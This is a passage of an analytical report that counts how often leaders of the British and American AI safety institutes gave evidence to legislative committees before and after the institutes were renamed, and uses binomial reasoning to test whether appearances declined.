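Private briefings are too poorly documented to compare. Donelan offered MPs a private showing of the institute's early work in December 2023, and Byrne's committee asked for its meeting in July 2026, but neither is confirmed to have taken place. The committee also met in private for 45 minutes before the October hearing. No witnesses are listed for that part, and members probably used it to plan their questions.

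### Who spoke to Congress

| Date | Committee | Speaker | Office held |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders of the institute** | | | |
| None found | | | |
| **Other people speaking about the institute or federal AI policy** | | | |
| 13 December 2023 | House Energy and Commerce | Saif Khan | Adviser to the Commerce Secretary |
| 22 May 2024 | House Science | Laurie Locascio | Director, NIST |
| 10 September 2025 | Senate Commerce (subcommittee) | Michael Kratsios | Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
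| 14 January 2026 | House Science (subcommittee) | Michael Kratsios | As above |
| July 2026 | House Science | Michael Kratsios | As above |

The table omits Elham Tabassi's October 2023 testimony because the government had not yet announced the institute. It is unclear whether Kratsios discussed the centre at the Senate hearing, but even without that hearing, officials from outside the institute spoke about it at least as often after June 2025 as before.

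Khan and Locascio filed written statements, and the House Science Committee's chairman sent further questions after Locascio's hearing. There is no known written evidence in the institute's own name and no known private briefing.

### What the searches could have missed

The British searches were keyword queries of web and news indexes, run on 4 December 2026, and did not include Parliament's database of witnesses. The American searches, which also ran to early December, did not include Congress.gov or the other official records of hearings.

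Searches like these are best at finding events that journalists or trade bodies wrote about. They could easily miss an institute researcher who sat on a panel of four in a little-noticed inquiry. Some of the earlier searches missed even the October 2026 hearing, which the press covered. The witnesses at the 25 October 2023 session of the Commons inquiry into AI governance, catalogued in UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023), remain unchecked, as do the witnesses before the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in 2025 and 2026.

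Missing sessions are probably more common in the earlier period, because AI safety was a bigger news story in 2026 than in 2024. If so, appearances could have fallen even if the counts don't show it.

### Comparing the periods

For Britain, the comparison runs from late June 2023, when Hogarth took up his post at the Taskforce, to the searches on 4 December 2026. That covers about 20 months before the renaming on 14 February 2025 and 22 months after it. With one appearance in each period, the rate was 0.60 a year before the renaming and 0.55 a year after.

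For five months of the earlier period, no Commons committee could have invited anyone, because Rishi Sunak called the general election on 22 May 2024 and the new committees did not have their members until late October. Excluding those months, the earlier rate is 0.8 appearances a year, and the rate seems to have fallen by about a third. This adjustment slightly overstates the fall, because Lords committees resumed work sooner.

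The change of a third comes entirely from dividing one by different numbers of months, so it is less substantial than it sounds. A better test is how often chance would produce the same result if the underlying rate had never changed. Each appearance would then have a probability of T1/(T1 + T2) of falling in the earlier period, where T1 and T2 are the lengths of the earlier and later periods. With 20 and 22 months, that is 20/42, or about 48%.

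The number of appearances in the earlier period follows a binomial distribution with that probability. With two appearances, the chance that one falls in each period is 2 × 0.476 × 0.524, or about 50%.

| Appearances before and after | Chance, using all 20 and 22 months | Chance, leaving out five election months |
|---|---|---|
| Two before, none after | 23% | 16% |
| One before, one after (the known count) | 50% | 48% |
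| None before, two after | 27% | 35% |

The actual result is the most likely one if nothing changed. But the test could not have detected a fall, because even if both appearances had come before the renaming, chance alone would produce that split about one time in four or one time in six. With three before and none after, the probability would still be 11%, or (20/42)³.

With one appearance after the renaming, there would have to be six before it, or five if the election months are excluded, for a result this lopsided to have less than the conventional 5% chance of occurring if the rate hadn't changed. The searches would have to have missed four or five earlier appearances and no later ones, which isn't likely. A smaller real fall could still have happened. The standard 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate runs from a fall of about 99% to a rise of about seventyfold.

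These calculations assume that appearances happen independently, which is doubtful. Four of the sessions in the British table took place within five weeks in late 2023, just after the Bletchley summit. Hogarth testified seven weeks before that summit, and de Zoete after a summer of incidents with AI agents. If committees take up AI safety when it is in the news, sessions will bunch, and chance will produce uneven splits more often than the binomial distribution predicts.

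The answer also depends on the dates the count covers. On 12 October 2026, the record showed one appearance before the renaming and none in the 20 months since, so an observer might have concluded that the institute's leaders had stopped testifying. A hearing the next day made the totals equal, at one each. If the count starts at the institute's founding in November 2023, it excludes Hogarth's evidence for the Taskforce, and appearances rise from zero before the renaming to one after it.

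In the United States, about 19 months passed between the institute's founding and its renaming in June 2025, and 18 months have passed since. There were no appearances in either period, so the binomial test cannot compare them. The lack of appearances also doesn't show that the underlying rates were the same. If leaders had been testifying at random about twice a year on average, each period would still have had roughly a 5% chance of containing no appearances.

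### Why did three years pass between British appearances?

The record does not show a fall in appearances after the change of focus. The 37-month gap between Hogarth's evidence and de Zoete's began 17 months before the institute changed its name. The new remit therefore can't have caused the first part of the gap, though it might have prolonged it.

If the change of focus reduced appearances anywhere, the human rights inquiry is the most likely case. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that the government had said the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which are both human rights subjects. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from a university researcher, a policy specialist and the broadcaster Kevin Fong in October 2025, and from two American professors that December. The institute may have seemed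 less relevant than it would have a year earlier, but members still asked Narayan about its tests in February. MPs also called de Zoete in October to talk about security, which the new remit had made more prominent, and that fits badly with this explanation.

A lack of settled leadership fits the later dates better. Adam Beaumont was only interim director from autumn 2025 to August 2026, and searches have found no appearance by him. De Zoete testified about two months after taking over. However, Oliver Ilott was director for most of the period without testimony, including the whole time between the institute's founding and its renaming, and searches have found no appearance by him either. Hogarth was chair throughout, so committees could always have asked for an experienced witness.

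The institute's leaders had already gone two years without appearing before Parliament when Beaumont arrived, so his background in intelligence doesn't explain why the appearances stopped. It might still have made him, or the ministers responsible for him, more cautious about public hearings. He was in charge during much of the human rights inquiry and during the business committee's sessions from April to July 2026.

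The change of government in 2024 accounts for about five months of the gap. After the election, committees began with the new ministers, and the institute was renamed only about three months after Kyle's first appearance. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 may also explain part of the delay in arranging a meeting that summer. It cannot explain a lasting absence, because de Zoete testified less than three months after the government announced it.

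### Did committees ask?

The dates best fit the explanation that committees seldom invited the institute. When Byrne's committee publicly invited it, the committee got a witness in three weeks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced on 22 September that the committee had also invited the institute to the October hearing. The next day, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne welcoming the plan for a hearing. Nothing in his letter suggests that he wanted to keep the institute away.

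Byrne told Wired that he wanted the hearing to expose the differences between the companies and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted, Infobae reported. De Zoete could help him make that case by confirming that the institute depended on voluntary access.

Other sessions gave MPs less reason to call the institute. On 16 June 2026 the Business and Trade Committee heard from representatives of start-ups and small firms, a public innovation agency and a small company's founder. Its inquiry was about AI at work, which had little to do with the institute's tests of dangerous capabilities. When the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan in September about the attack on Hugging Face, she asked about reporting requirements and whether voluntary commitments were enough. Those are mostly policy questions, and an institute official would have had to leave such questions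 to Narayan under the Osmotherly Rules.

Committees' formal responsibilities don't seem to have determined which of them questioned the institute's leaders. The Commons science committee scrutinised the institute's department until July 2026, but searches have found no session at which it questioned those leaders. De Zoete works for the Cabinet Office, but Byrne's committee, which finally heard him, scrutinises the business department. Byrne's interest in the subject probably mattered more than his committee's remit.

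This explanation has a weakness, because committees don't publish every invitation. If a clerk asked for Ilott in 2024 and the department offered a minister, outsiders might see only the minister's name on the witness list. Byrne's request in July shows that at least one committee wanted to speak to the institute some time before it managed to. The lack of known invitations is therefore only moderate evidence that committees made none.

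Ministers answered questions that the institute's staff could have answered better, but they did so as much in late 2023, when Camrose and Donelan testified, as in 2026. This helps explain why staff appearances are rare, but not any decline after the change of focus. Narayan was not on the witness list for the October hearing, and the two officials who joined de Zoete did not take his place.

### The American dates

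In Washington, the evidence suggests that different officials now speak for the institute, but not that its leaders speak more or less often. Officials from the Commerce Department and NIST described its work in 2023 and 2024. Since September 2025, the only known witness has been Kratsios, from the White House. The change of president in January 2025 could explain this at least as well as the institute's new name in June.

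In April 2025 a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek without anyone from the institute. The institute still had its old name, so the renaming cannot be the reason for its absence. The vacancy left by Elizabeth Kelly's departure in February is a more plausible reason. The centre's rapid changes of director in 2026 could have had the same effect.

Kelly was in post from February 2024, so vacancies do not explain the year before she left. During that time Congress was considering bills to authorise her institute, and she spoke publicly about its work at a think tank. If she didn't testify either, whatever kept the institute's leaders out of hearings began well before the Trump administration gave it a new purpose. The simplest possibility is that the department preferred to send more senior officials, as it did when Locascio asked the House to fund the institute.
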